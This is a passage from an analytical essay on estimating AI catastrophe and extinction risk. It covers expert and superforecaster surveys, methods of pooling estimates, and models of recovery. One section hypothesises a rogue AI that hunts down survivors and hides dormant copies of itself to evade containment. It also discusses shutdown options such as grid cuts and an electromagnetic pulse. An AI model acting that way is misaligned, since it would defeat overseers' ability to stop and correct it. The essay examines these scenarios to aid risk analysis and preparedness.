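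Wording had an even larger effect on questions about timing. Participants gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave full automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2116. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that answers depend on wording and that the project therefore keeps asking the same question in several ways.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the survey, including that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If many sceptics did the same, the medians are too high. They could also be too low, if worried researchers were less willing to spend time on a questionnaire. About 85% of those invited didn't respond, so the answers alone can't rule out a large error in either direction.

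### Newer surveys and panels

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that most were not preoccupied with existential threats. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

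Researchers may disagree partly because some know the arguments about AI risk better than others. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which Carlsmith relies on. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. The survey can't show whether learning about the arguments made people worried or whether worried people went looking for them.

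Self-selected audiences can give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%. The organizers had added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may also have raised the answers. By contrast, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes in March 2026, with about three percentage points of that from AI, according to the updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

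The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) publicized the survey by Saeri and colleagues, whose threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the tournament's. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This opinion about policy doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe, because someone could reasonably want to slow down because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because of job losses.

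The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it possible to distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens during this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. On this question, at least, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts.

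A later wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, returned to the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying. Panellists estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from any source and, separately, the chance that AI would directly cause one. The word "directly" suggests a narrow test of what counts as caused by AI.

Reports of such panels also need careful reading. The panel's first report presented 23% as the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

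### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date as a separate question. Four of the 38 concerned AI: three were about scores on standard tests, and one was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

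| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. A single result would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

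This evidence concerns who understands the pace of AI, but the two groups also disagree about what happens once powerful AI exists. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. The comparison is rough, because the later question didn't specify a cause or define extinction. Still, even when both groups assumed that such AI would arrive, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters'. Someone who trusts the experts more about the speed of progress therefore has much less reason to trust them more about the danger.

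The experts may also expect technology in general to advance quickly. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. These were mostly different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but the same optimism could have made the AI forecasts more accurate and the hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

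The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from another survey, in which people who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

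Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Skill on such questions may consist largely of not expecting much to happen, which makes forecasts more accurate in most years but would make them much less accurate in the year an unprecedented disaster began.

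The experts' views have a different problem, which is selection bias. The organizers recruited partly through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk has long been a major concern. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who think AI is harmless also seldom make a career of studying its dangers. If most experts take the danger seriously, that is therefore weaker evidence than a similar majority among structural engineers who had inspected a bridge. But this bias doesn't show that the experts are wrong, because good arguments would also draw people into the field.

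Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seemed to favour the sceptics. The best-scoring superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24%, though there were only five experts in that group. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasting with each other for years, but they were no better at predicting experts' answers.

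Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, and as Alexander points out, humanity's survival to that date would hardly distinguish a 3% forecast of extinction from the superforecasters' 0.38%. The first forecast gives survival a 97% chance and the second gives it 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03. A single coin toss landing heads is about equally strong evidence that the coin lands heads 51.5% of the time rather than 50%.

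Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format in which people answer. In a public survey alongside the tournament, college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An institute staff member thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect in the public survey was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

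This evidence supports leaning towards the experts on how fast AI will improve. But I don't think it provides a strong reason to believe either group over the other on whether powerful AI would kill people.

### Pooling the answers

Anyone who wants a single figure from a group still has to choose how to combine its answers. Suppose five people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, the arithmetic mean is 13.2%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which Froolow used, is 3.5%.

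Changing one answer at a time shows what each average responds to:

| Invented answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which is useful if those answers are careless. But it misleads when a group consists of two camps. If six people say 0.1% and five say 20%, the median is 0.1%, but if one person switches from the first camp to the second, it becomes 20%. In such a group, the median mostly depends on which camp the organizers recruited more people from.

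The arithmetic mean takes the size of high answers into account. It is the right choice for a decision-maker who thinks each person is equally likely to have the correct probability, for the same reason it was right for a risk that might be either 1% or 49%. But it gives careless high answers a lot of influence. Some people write 50% when they mean they have no idea. If a tenth of the respondents did this, the mean would be 5% even if everyone else answered zero.

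If everyone learns something that should triple their odds, the geometric mean of their odds triples too, so the analyst gets the same result by pooling the answers before or after the news. The arithmetic mean doesn't generally behave this way. The drawback of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to tiny answers. In the second row of the table, one person moved from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the group's estimate fell by about three quarters, though few people can tell two such small probabilities apart with any confidence. A single answer of zero makes the pooled estimate zero whatever the others say, and seven participants in the tournament gave exactly zero for AI extinction.

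All three averages always fall within the range of the answers, but the pooled estimate should sometimes fall outside it. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would have odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%, but all three averages give 10%. If the two people had found the same evidence, 10% would be right. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so there is little reason to move their average closer to zero or one.

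On the tournament's short-range questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking the median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. On the AI benchmarks, most people in both groups guessed too low, and no way of averaging their forecasts could have corrected that.

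## Estimating the chance of recovery

Participants in the 2022 tournament generally thought AI was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, so they must have expected humanity to survive most AI catastrophes. People seldom state such expectations directly, and survival is only part of recovery. To estimate the probability of recovery, an analyst has to ask what defences could stop a disaster from becoming permanent and how well they would work against AI.

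### Three lines of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three phases, each with a matching defence. In the origin phase, something starts to do damage. In the scaling phase, the damage grows into a global catastrophe. In the endgame, the catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who eventually die out. Prevention keeps the disaster from starting, response stops it before it becomes global, and resilience lets some people live through a global catastrophe and rebuild.

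A disaster has to get past all three defences to cause extinction, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the disaster starts, g the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, p is 1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, but subtracting a fixed number of percentage points reduces p more when the probability is smaller. Lowering c from 20% to 15% reduces p from 1% to 0.75%, while lowering e from 10% to 5% reduces it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare how many times their money could halve each probability.

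A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, nobody can keep the damage local after a large asteroid hits the Earth, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When all three defences have a decent chance of working, a funder with a large budget should usually pay for all of them, because the cheapest improvements to any one soon run out, though a small budget may run out first.

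The formula also shows why a recovery probability means little unless we know when the catastrophe is supposed to begin. In the invented case, an analyst who counts from the first damage has an onset probability of 20% and a 95% chance of avoiding extinction after that. For an analyst who counts from the point where the disaster becomes global, the figures are 10% and 90%. Both get a 1% probability of extinction, but combining the first analyst's onset probability with the second's chance of avoiding extinction would give 2%.

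Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cover only extinction, and they acknowledge that they leave out how one defence can affect another. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease but may also slow research on a treatment.

### What recovery has to restore

MichaelA (2020), in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, notes that the "likelihood of recovery" could refer to the recovery of population, economic output, political institutions or values, and some of these may be likely when others are not. For an estimate of total risk, recovery means avoiding all three permanent outcomes. People must survive, keep or regain the ability to run a viable civilization, and keep or regain meaningful influence over its future.

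In scenario A of the invented example, loss of control of AI, the recovery probability is 40%. One way to arrive at that figure, again with invented numbers, is to follow 100 futures in which the catastrophe has begun:

- Some people survive in 80 of them.
- In 64 of those 80, the survivors have a viable civilization or can rebuild one.
- In 40 of those 64, they also keep or regain their influence over the future.

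Someone who looked only at survival would put the recovery probability at 80%, twice as high as it should be.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an outcome can become permanent during the catastrophe as well as after it. People might lose all chance of regaining control in the first week, even if most of them live for decades.

In other futures, it may take centuries to find out whether people recover. Suppose that by 2100 people have recovered in 30 of the 100 futures and permanently lost the chance to recover in 45, while the other 25 are undecided. The recovery probability is 30% if all the undecided futures count as failures and 55% if they all count as successes. The analyst's estimate of 40% assumes that people will eventually recover in 10 of the 25. It is better to state that assumption than to count a future as a failure just because people haven't recovered by 2100.

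One commenter on MichaelA's proposal doubted that a formal model of recovery would be worth building, because its results would depend almost entirely on its assumptions. MichaelA replied that a model might still show which assumptions cause the disagreement. Identifying those assumptions is a more realistic aim than calculating a precise probability, and published figures can also help with that.

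### Recovery figures in published estimates

Carlsmith's step model contains a recovery estimate, although he did not present it as one. His first four premises multiply to 13.5%, the chance that power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The last two, at 40% and 95%, multiply to 38%, the chance that such damage leads to a permanent catastrophe. He therefore in effect gave humanity a 62% chance of avoiding permanent catastrophe after the damage.

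The 95% is the chance that losing power permanently would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future. If we count any permanent loss of human influence as a permanent outcome, whatever its effect on that value, we leave out the 95% and the recovery probability is 60%.

Both figures are probably too high for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because a trillion dollars of damage is much less severe. Suppose only 60% of Carlsmith's high-impact failures became that deadly, and these included all the ones that led to permanent catastrophe. The chance of a permanent catastrophe after so many deaths would be 0.38/0.60, or 63%, and the chance of avoiding one would be 37% instead of 62%.

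The same division helps show where Carlsmith and Soares disagree. Soares's figures give a 73% chance of a high-impact failure and a 95% chance that such a failure becomes permanent, which leaves a 5% chance of recovering from it. Compared with Carlsmith, Soares thought a failure was about five times as likely, and that a failure was about two and a half times as likely to become permanent. Research on how to stop an AI that has already done great damage would address only the second difference.

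The tournament allows a similar calculation if we divide the forecasts for extinction by AI by the forecasts for catastrophe caused by AI.

| Group and deadline | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

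For 2100, this suggests that the superforecasters expected humanity to survive about 82% of AI catastrophes, and the experts 75%. The two groups disagreed much more about the chance of onset, which the experts put almost six times as high.

These percentages are only a rough guide because each is one median divided by another, and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 8%, respectively. The medians are 10% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, which gives a ratio of 10%. But the three people's own ratios are 50%, 1% and 40%, none of which is close to 10%. An organizer with the individual answers could avoid this problem by calculating each person's ratio first.

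The deadline also lowers the ratio, because some catastrophes that begin before it would cause extinction only later. The tournament asked about extinction, so the 75% and 82% include futures in which the survivors never rebuild or never regain control. The forecasters' estimate of the chance of full recovery could be much lower.

Froolow surveyed 42 people and asked more directly about control. The 28 who did not consider themselves experts thought there was about an even chance that humans could correct a misbehaving AI. The 14 self-described experts put that chance at about one in four. This was the only step on which the groups differed greatly, and it accounted for almost all of the difference in their overall estimates.

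Fourteen people with loosely defined expertise cannot tell us the right answer. People who expect humans to fail may also be more likely to study the subject. But the result suggests that recovery deserves more attention, since the two groups largely agreed on how things might start to go wrong.

### How many people have to survive

Some parts of recovery, such as whether scattered survivors could feed themselves, don't depend on AI. Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the collapse of civilization would soon wipe out the survivors in three catastrophes of increasing severity. She describes her conclusions in words such as "very unlikely". *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) lists the probability ranges she attached to them.

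| Initial deaths | Other damage | Initial survivors | People she expects to live on | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Tens of millions or more | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% | The same, but more severe | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands | 10% to 30% |

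Even with no other damage, she thinks extinction would become more likely than not only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people were left.

She argues first that survivors would have a grace period, when they could live on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. Four billion survivors would exhaust the supplies within months to a year, and she expects violent competition for them. A much smaller population could live on them for years. More than a billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves, and many of them would need little training.

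The Franklin expedition to the Arctic is another reason for caution about recovery. Its more than 100 well-equipped men all died in a place where the local Inuit lived successfully. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have tools, books and people with local knowledge. She searched a popular survival handbook for the skills that such expeditions had lacked and found almost all of them.

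A population also needs enough people to avoid serious inbreeding, and she puts this minimum at 100 to 1,000. To see how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction, suppose the 800,000 survivors of the worst catastrophe live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

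With 80 groups of 10,000 people, each with the same 99% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, the highest she would accept, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 1 in 5,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. Droughts and local diseases would affect some groups and miss others, but a long winter would affect them all. In a hypothetical case with a 5% chance of a single event killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were.

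She calls the work a first step. She spent one to ten hours on most questions and says her sources for estimating supplies are particularly poor. She also leaves out second catastrophes, permanent stagnation and dystopias. Her figures therefore cover only the first part of recovery, which is whether at least some people survive the next few decades.

### Rebuilding civilization

In a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later, Rodriguez asked whether survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would regain modern technology before something else wiped them out.

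Farming began independently in several parts of the world soon after the climate became stable, so she expects it to return quickly. The return of industry is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Her central guess is that a farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialize, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. A more pessimistic estimate assumes that the Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident and that another would take about 90,000 years on average.

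Survivors would have advantages, such as scrap metal, working examples of machines and some of the world's 2.6 million libraries. She guesses that these and other factors would make recovery between 3 and 90 times as fast, reducing the time to between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 years in the pessimistic version.

The estimated speed-up is the product of several separate guesses. The largest is that surviving institutions and values would make recovery 5 to 10 times as fast, which she calls very speculative. The other factors alone would multiply the speed by about 0.5 to 9, so recovery might take longer than the original development did.

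To turn a recovery time into a probability, imagine a race between recovery and natural extinction, each of which could happen in any year. If recovery takes an average of R years and extinction an average of E years, then

P(recovery comes first) = E / (E + R)

The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the chance of natural extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, Rodriguez's estimate of the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. The shorter record of our own species rules out only rates above about 1 in 14,000 per year. If the true rate were that high and recovery took 30,000 years, the chance of recovery would be 14,000/44,000, or 32%.

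The lower figure is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the estimate depends on how long rebuilding takes. Societies have sometimes failed to recover useful knowledge for many generations. The Roman skill of building with concrete was largely lost until 1824, even though people could still examine the Pantheon. Survivors might also lack easily accessible fuel, though a single American surface mine produced twice as much coal in 2018 as Britain did in 1850.

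Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are likely to be substantially wrong, and the 97% is not her current estimate. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Collapsing more than once

Even a civilization that recovers fully could collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, by the forum user Arepo, therefore models a chain of states instead of a single recovery. A civilization moves between struggling for survival, preindustrial life, industry and a "time of perils", when it has technology that could destroy it. The chain ends in extinction or in settlements around other stars, which Arepo treats as lasting safety.

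In the simplest version, every civilization that reaches the time of perils has the same prospects. Let s be its chance of reaching safety directly, k its chance of collapsing, and r the chance of returning to the time of perils after a collapse. The chance of eventually reaching safety is then

s / (1 − k × r)

With invented values of 50% for s, 40% for k and 90% for r, and a 10% chance of extinction, the chance that things eventually go well is 78%. After a collapse, it is 0.90 × 78%, or 70%. This is lower than the 90% chance of recovery because a recovered civilization has to face the same dangers again.

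In Arepo's second version, each new civilization can be worse off than the last, perhaps because earlier ones used up the easily accessible fuel and phosphorus. Suppose the chance of reaching safety falls by ten percentage points after every collapse and the chance of another collapse rises by ten. The chance of eventual safety is then 72% today and 54% after one collapse, so one collapse lowers it by 18 percentage points instead of 8.

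The third version models the time of perils year by year, so it also accounts for smaller setbacks. If the chance of a major collapse is 0.2% a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years raises the total chance of a collapse by about 2 percentage points. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers that chance by about 0.4%.

These are toy figures, and Arepo has not fitted the models to evidence. The models also barely cover AI. Their end state, settling other stars, is a much higher standard than avoiding the three permanent outcomes. Someone who would count a stable civilization on Earth as a success would need a different end state.

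Using these models still requires a choice about what counts as recovery. If people rebuild after an AI catastrophe and a volcano destroys their civilization 5,000 years later, an analyst could attribute the loss to either disaster. One sensible rule is to count the later loss as a failure to recover only to the extent that the first catastrophe made it more likely. In the version with declining prospects, the loss counted this way would be part of the 18 percentage points.

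### When AI systems work against recovery

The survivors Rodriguez considers face hunger, cold and one another. After a loss of control, survivors might also face AI systems that are still running and have reasons to stop them from recovering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk, because an agent that deliberately tries to reach everyone can anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them.

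That would undermine the assumption of independence. A drought in Peru wouldn't affect a group in New Zealand, but an AI that searched for every group might reach both. If there were a 20% chance that it found and killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 20%, whatever the calculation with 800 groups gives. Rodriguez's estimates for rebuilding would apply even less well to this case, since they compare the speed of recovery only with natural dangers.

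Forecasters have expected AI catastrophes to be unusually deadly. Grilo used 2022 predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity this century. Forecasters gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill 10% to 95% of people, and a 7.2% chance that it would kill more. These figures imply that such an AI catastrophe would have a 75% chance of killing more than 95% of people, compared with 4% for nuclear war and 9% for engineered organisms.

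Grilo combined these predictions with Rodriguez's work and estimated a 2.84% chance of extinction from AI. This estimate treats survivors of an AI catastrophe much like survivors of a war, so it is probably too low if the AI would pursue them. The Metaculus figures are also inconsistent, since the chance of a loss of more than 95% is 4.16% from any cause but 7.2% from AI alone.

The tournament provides weaker evidence in the same direction. The superforecasters' medians imply that 18% of AI catastrophes by 2100 would end in extinction, compared with 11% of catastrophes from all causes. Both figures are ratios of medians, so the difference may not mean much.

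On the other hand, AI systems depend on things that people can attack or that a catastrophe might destroy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. A war that wrecked the power grid might kill billions of people and also disable the AI. A hostile AI would therefore have a reason to keep industry running, at least until it could do without human workers. It might also leave harmless survivors alone, as some teams in the tournament argued. People could then be quite likely to survive, even if they were unlikely to regain influence.

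Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. This is a useful way to divide a recovery estimate. For example, the 40% for scenario A could mean that regaining control is impossible in 50 of the 100 futures and that people recover in 40 of the other 50.

For the costly cases, he describes two tasks that must come before rebuilding. The first is containment, which means stopping the AI from operating freely, if necessary by shutting down networks, computing centres or even electricity. The second is neutralizing the threat before turning anything back on, because an AI might have hidden dormant copies of itself on other devices, and restoring the power too early would let it start again. A government recovering from a war or an earthquake doesn't risk restarting the disaster by restoring electricity.

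Containing a rogue AI can itself do great harm. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization, examines three options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and with global reach: detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialized AI to fight the rogue system. The first two would also damage systems that people need for recovery.

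The formula p = c × g × e leaves out this kind of interaction. Suppose an emergency shutdown lowers g, the chance that the disaster becomes global, from 50% to 30%, but also raises e from 10% to 15% by depriving people of food and medicine. The product g × e falls from 5% to 4.5%. If e rose to 20% instead, the product would be 6%, and the shutdown would have made extinction more likely.

Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society for the side effects of a shutdown, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. He expects leaders to order a shutdown more readily if they know people can survive it. He also wants engineers to build limits that no AI could get around, such as physical switches for cutting the power. These could make a shutdown possible, though still harmful, in some futures where it would otherwise be impossible. If they did so in ten of the 50 impossible futures,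 and people recovered in 80% of those ten, as in the other futures where a shutdown is harmful, the probability of recovery would rise from 40% to 48%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because those ten would be among the hardest cases.

Recovery also depends on how quickly the catastrophe unfolds and how quickly people respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed was to find out who or what was responsible. Officials who wrongly suspect a foreign government may lose time or retaliate against it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss of control as more likely than an instantaneous one. A gradual loss would give people more time to notice the problem, but they might also become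 more dependent on the systems they would have to switch off.

Most of the research on responding to a loss of control is very recent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a problem for emergency planners, and Gruetzemacher offers a more detailed scheme for choosing a response. This work can help an analyst list what recovery would require, but doesn't supply a probability. Estimates such as Carlsmith's 62% are still personal judgements, and no incident has yet tested them.

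### Are other AI catastrophes easier to recover from?

In the invented example, the probability of recovery is 40% after a loss of control and 95% after catastrophic human misuse of AI. There are good reasons to doubt that the difference is always so large, although a difference seems natural because a misused AI still obeys someone and a pathogen doesn't make plans.

People can also work against recovery. A group that wanted to kill everyone could use an obedient AI to design several diseases and hold some back to release when survivors left their shelters. A dictator with loyal AI systems might permanently exclude everyone else from power. Opponents of past dictators could hope that soldiers and officials would change sides, but they could not expect that of machines that reliably followed orders. The dictator's subjects would have lost their influence, but whether one person's rule counts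 as the permanent loss of human influence depends on the definition.

A severe enough disaster could be very hard to recover from, even without a continuing enemy. Rodriguez estimates a 10% to 30% chance that a catastrophe killing 99.99% of people would lead fairly directly to extinction, not counting cases where people survive but never rebuild. If an AI-designed pandemic led to a nuclear war and together they killed that many people, a recovery probability of 95% would be too high.

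Some losses of control could also be comparatively easy to reverse. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately resists people, from accidental ones. In an accidental case, for example, many automated systems might compete for electricity or money too quickly for anyone to intervene. An automatic circuit-breaker, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, might end such an incident by cutting the connections between the systems.

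A catastrophe's features are therefore a better guide to the chance of recovery than its label. The important features include how many people survive, what they have left, and whether anyone or anything continues to oppose them. If scenario B covers both a pandemic that ends by itself and a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, the analyst should estimate the chance of recovery for each separately and then combine the estimates.

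This could change which danger looks more important. In the invented example, A contributes 6% to the risk of a permanent outcome, while B contributes 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%. B would match A only if its chance of recovery were 25%. Someone who thinks misuse is as serious as loss of control must therefore expect a chance of recovery much lower than 95% or a chance of onset much higher than 8%.

### When a lower recovery probability is good news

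Suppose governments introduce better monitoring and automatic shutdowns, which prevent many losses of control. These measures would probably work best against the less capable systems, whose disasters people would have been most likely to survive and reverse. In 1,000 futures of the invented example, the effect on scenario A might be:

| | Before the measures | After the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the catastrophe begins | 100 | 65 |
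| Futures in which humanity recovers | 40 | 10 |
| Futures with a permanent outcome | 60 | 55 |
| Recovery probability | 40% | 15% |
| Chance of a permanent outcome through A | 6% | 5.5% |

The measures have prevented 30 recoverable catastrophes and 5 permanent ones, so a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are permanent. The recovery probability therefore falls from 40% to 15%, even though the ability to recover from any given catastrophe hasn't worsened. A government that judged its policy by the recovery probability would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

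For the same reason, an analyst who lowers the estimate of onset after a new safeguard cannot automatically keep the old recovery probability. Doing so here would give 0.065 × 0.60, or 3.9%, instead of the correct 5.5%. The analyst has to work out which catastrophes the safeguard prevents and re-estimate the chance of recovery from those that remain.

Preventing milder disasters could also remove warnings that would have led people to prevent worse ones. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to provide such warnings. If losing these warnings led to six more permanent outcomes among the 1,000 futures, the total would be 61, slightly higher than before the measures. Near misses can provide warnings without the deaths, which is a reason to investigate them thoroughly.

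## Combining scenarios into one total

An analyst who has estimated onset and recovery for each scenario can add the resulting probabilities to get a total only if no two scenarios can happen in the same future and every probability is a share of the same set of futures. If two scenarios can happen in the same future, adding their probabilities counts that future twice and makes the total too high.

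### Rules and limits

The chance that at least one of two events happens depends on how they are related:

- If the events exclude each other, like a die landing on 1 and the same throw landing on 2, add them: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- If they are independent, multiply the chances that each one doesn't happen and subtract the product from one: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).
- Otherwise, add them and subtract the overlap: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

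Adding the probabilities and subtracting the overlap works in every case. The overlap is zero for events that exclude each other and P(A) × P(B) for independent ones, so the other two formulas are shortcuts for those two cases. With three events, you subtract the overlap of each pair from the sum and then add back the chance that all three happen.

Analysts seldom know the overlap, but the answer always lies between two limits:

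largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 1, if the sum is higher)

The total equals the lower limit when the less likely events happen only in futures that also contain the most likely one. It equals the upper limit when no two events happen together or, if their probabilities add up to more than 1, when every future contains at least one of the events.

These limits can be far apart. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 risks, and 21.5% to one of them. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be little more than 20%.

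### Totals for the invented example

In the invented example, loss of control (A) has a 10% chance of beginning and catastrophic misuse (B) has an 8% chance. The chance that at least one begins is therefore between 10% and 18%. If they are independent, 100 of 1,000 futures contain A, 80 contain B, and 8 of these contain both. That leaves 172 different futures, or 17.2%. The product gives the same result:

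1 − 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.172

For permanent outcomes, A contributes 6% and B contributes 0.4%. Together they contribute between 6.0% and 6.4%, depending on how much they overlap. Scenario C, gradual disempowerment, excludes a catastrophe by definition, so it can't overlap with A or B. Adding its 3% gives a total between 9.0% and 9.4%. An analyst can therefore state this total to within half a percentage point without knowing how A and B are related, which isn't possible for onset.

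C cannot happen alongside a catastrophe, so its 3% should be added to the combined probability of A and B. If A and B are independent, the total is (1 − 0.94 × 0.996) + 0.03, or 9.4%. Putting all three figures into the formula for independent events gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.996 × 0.97, or 9.2%, which looks reasonable but wrongly treats C as independent of the other two.

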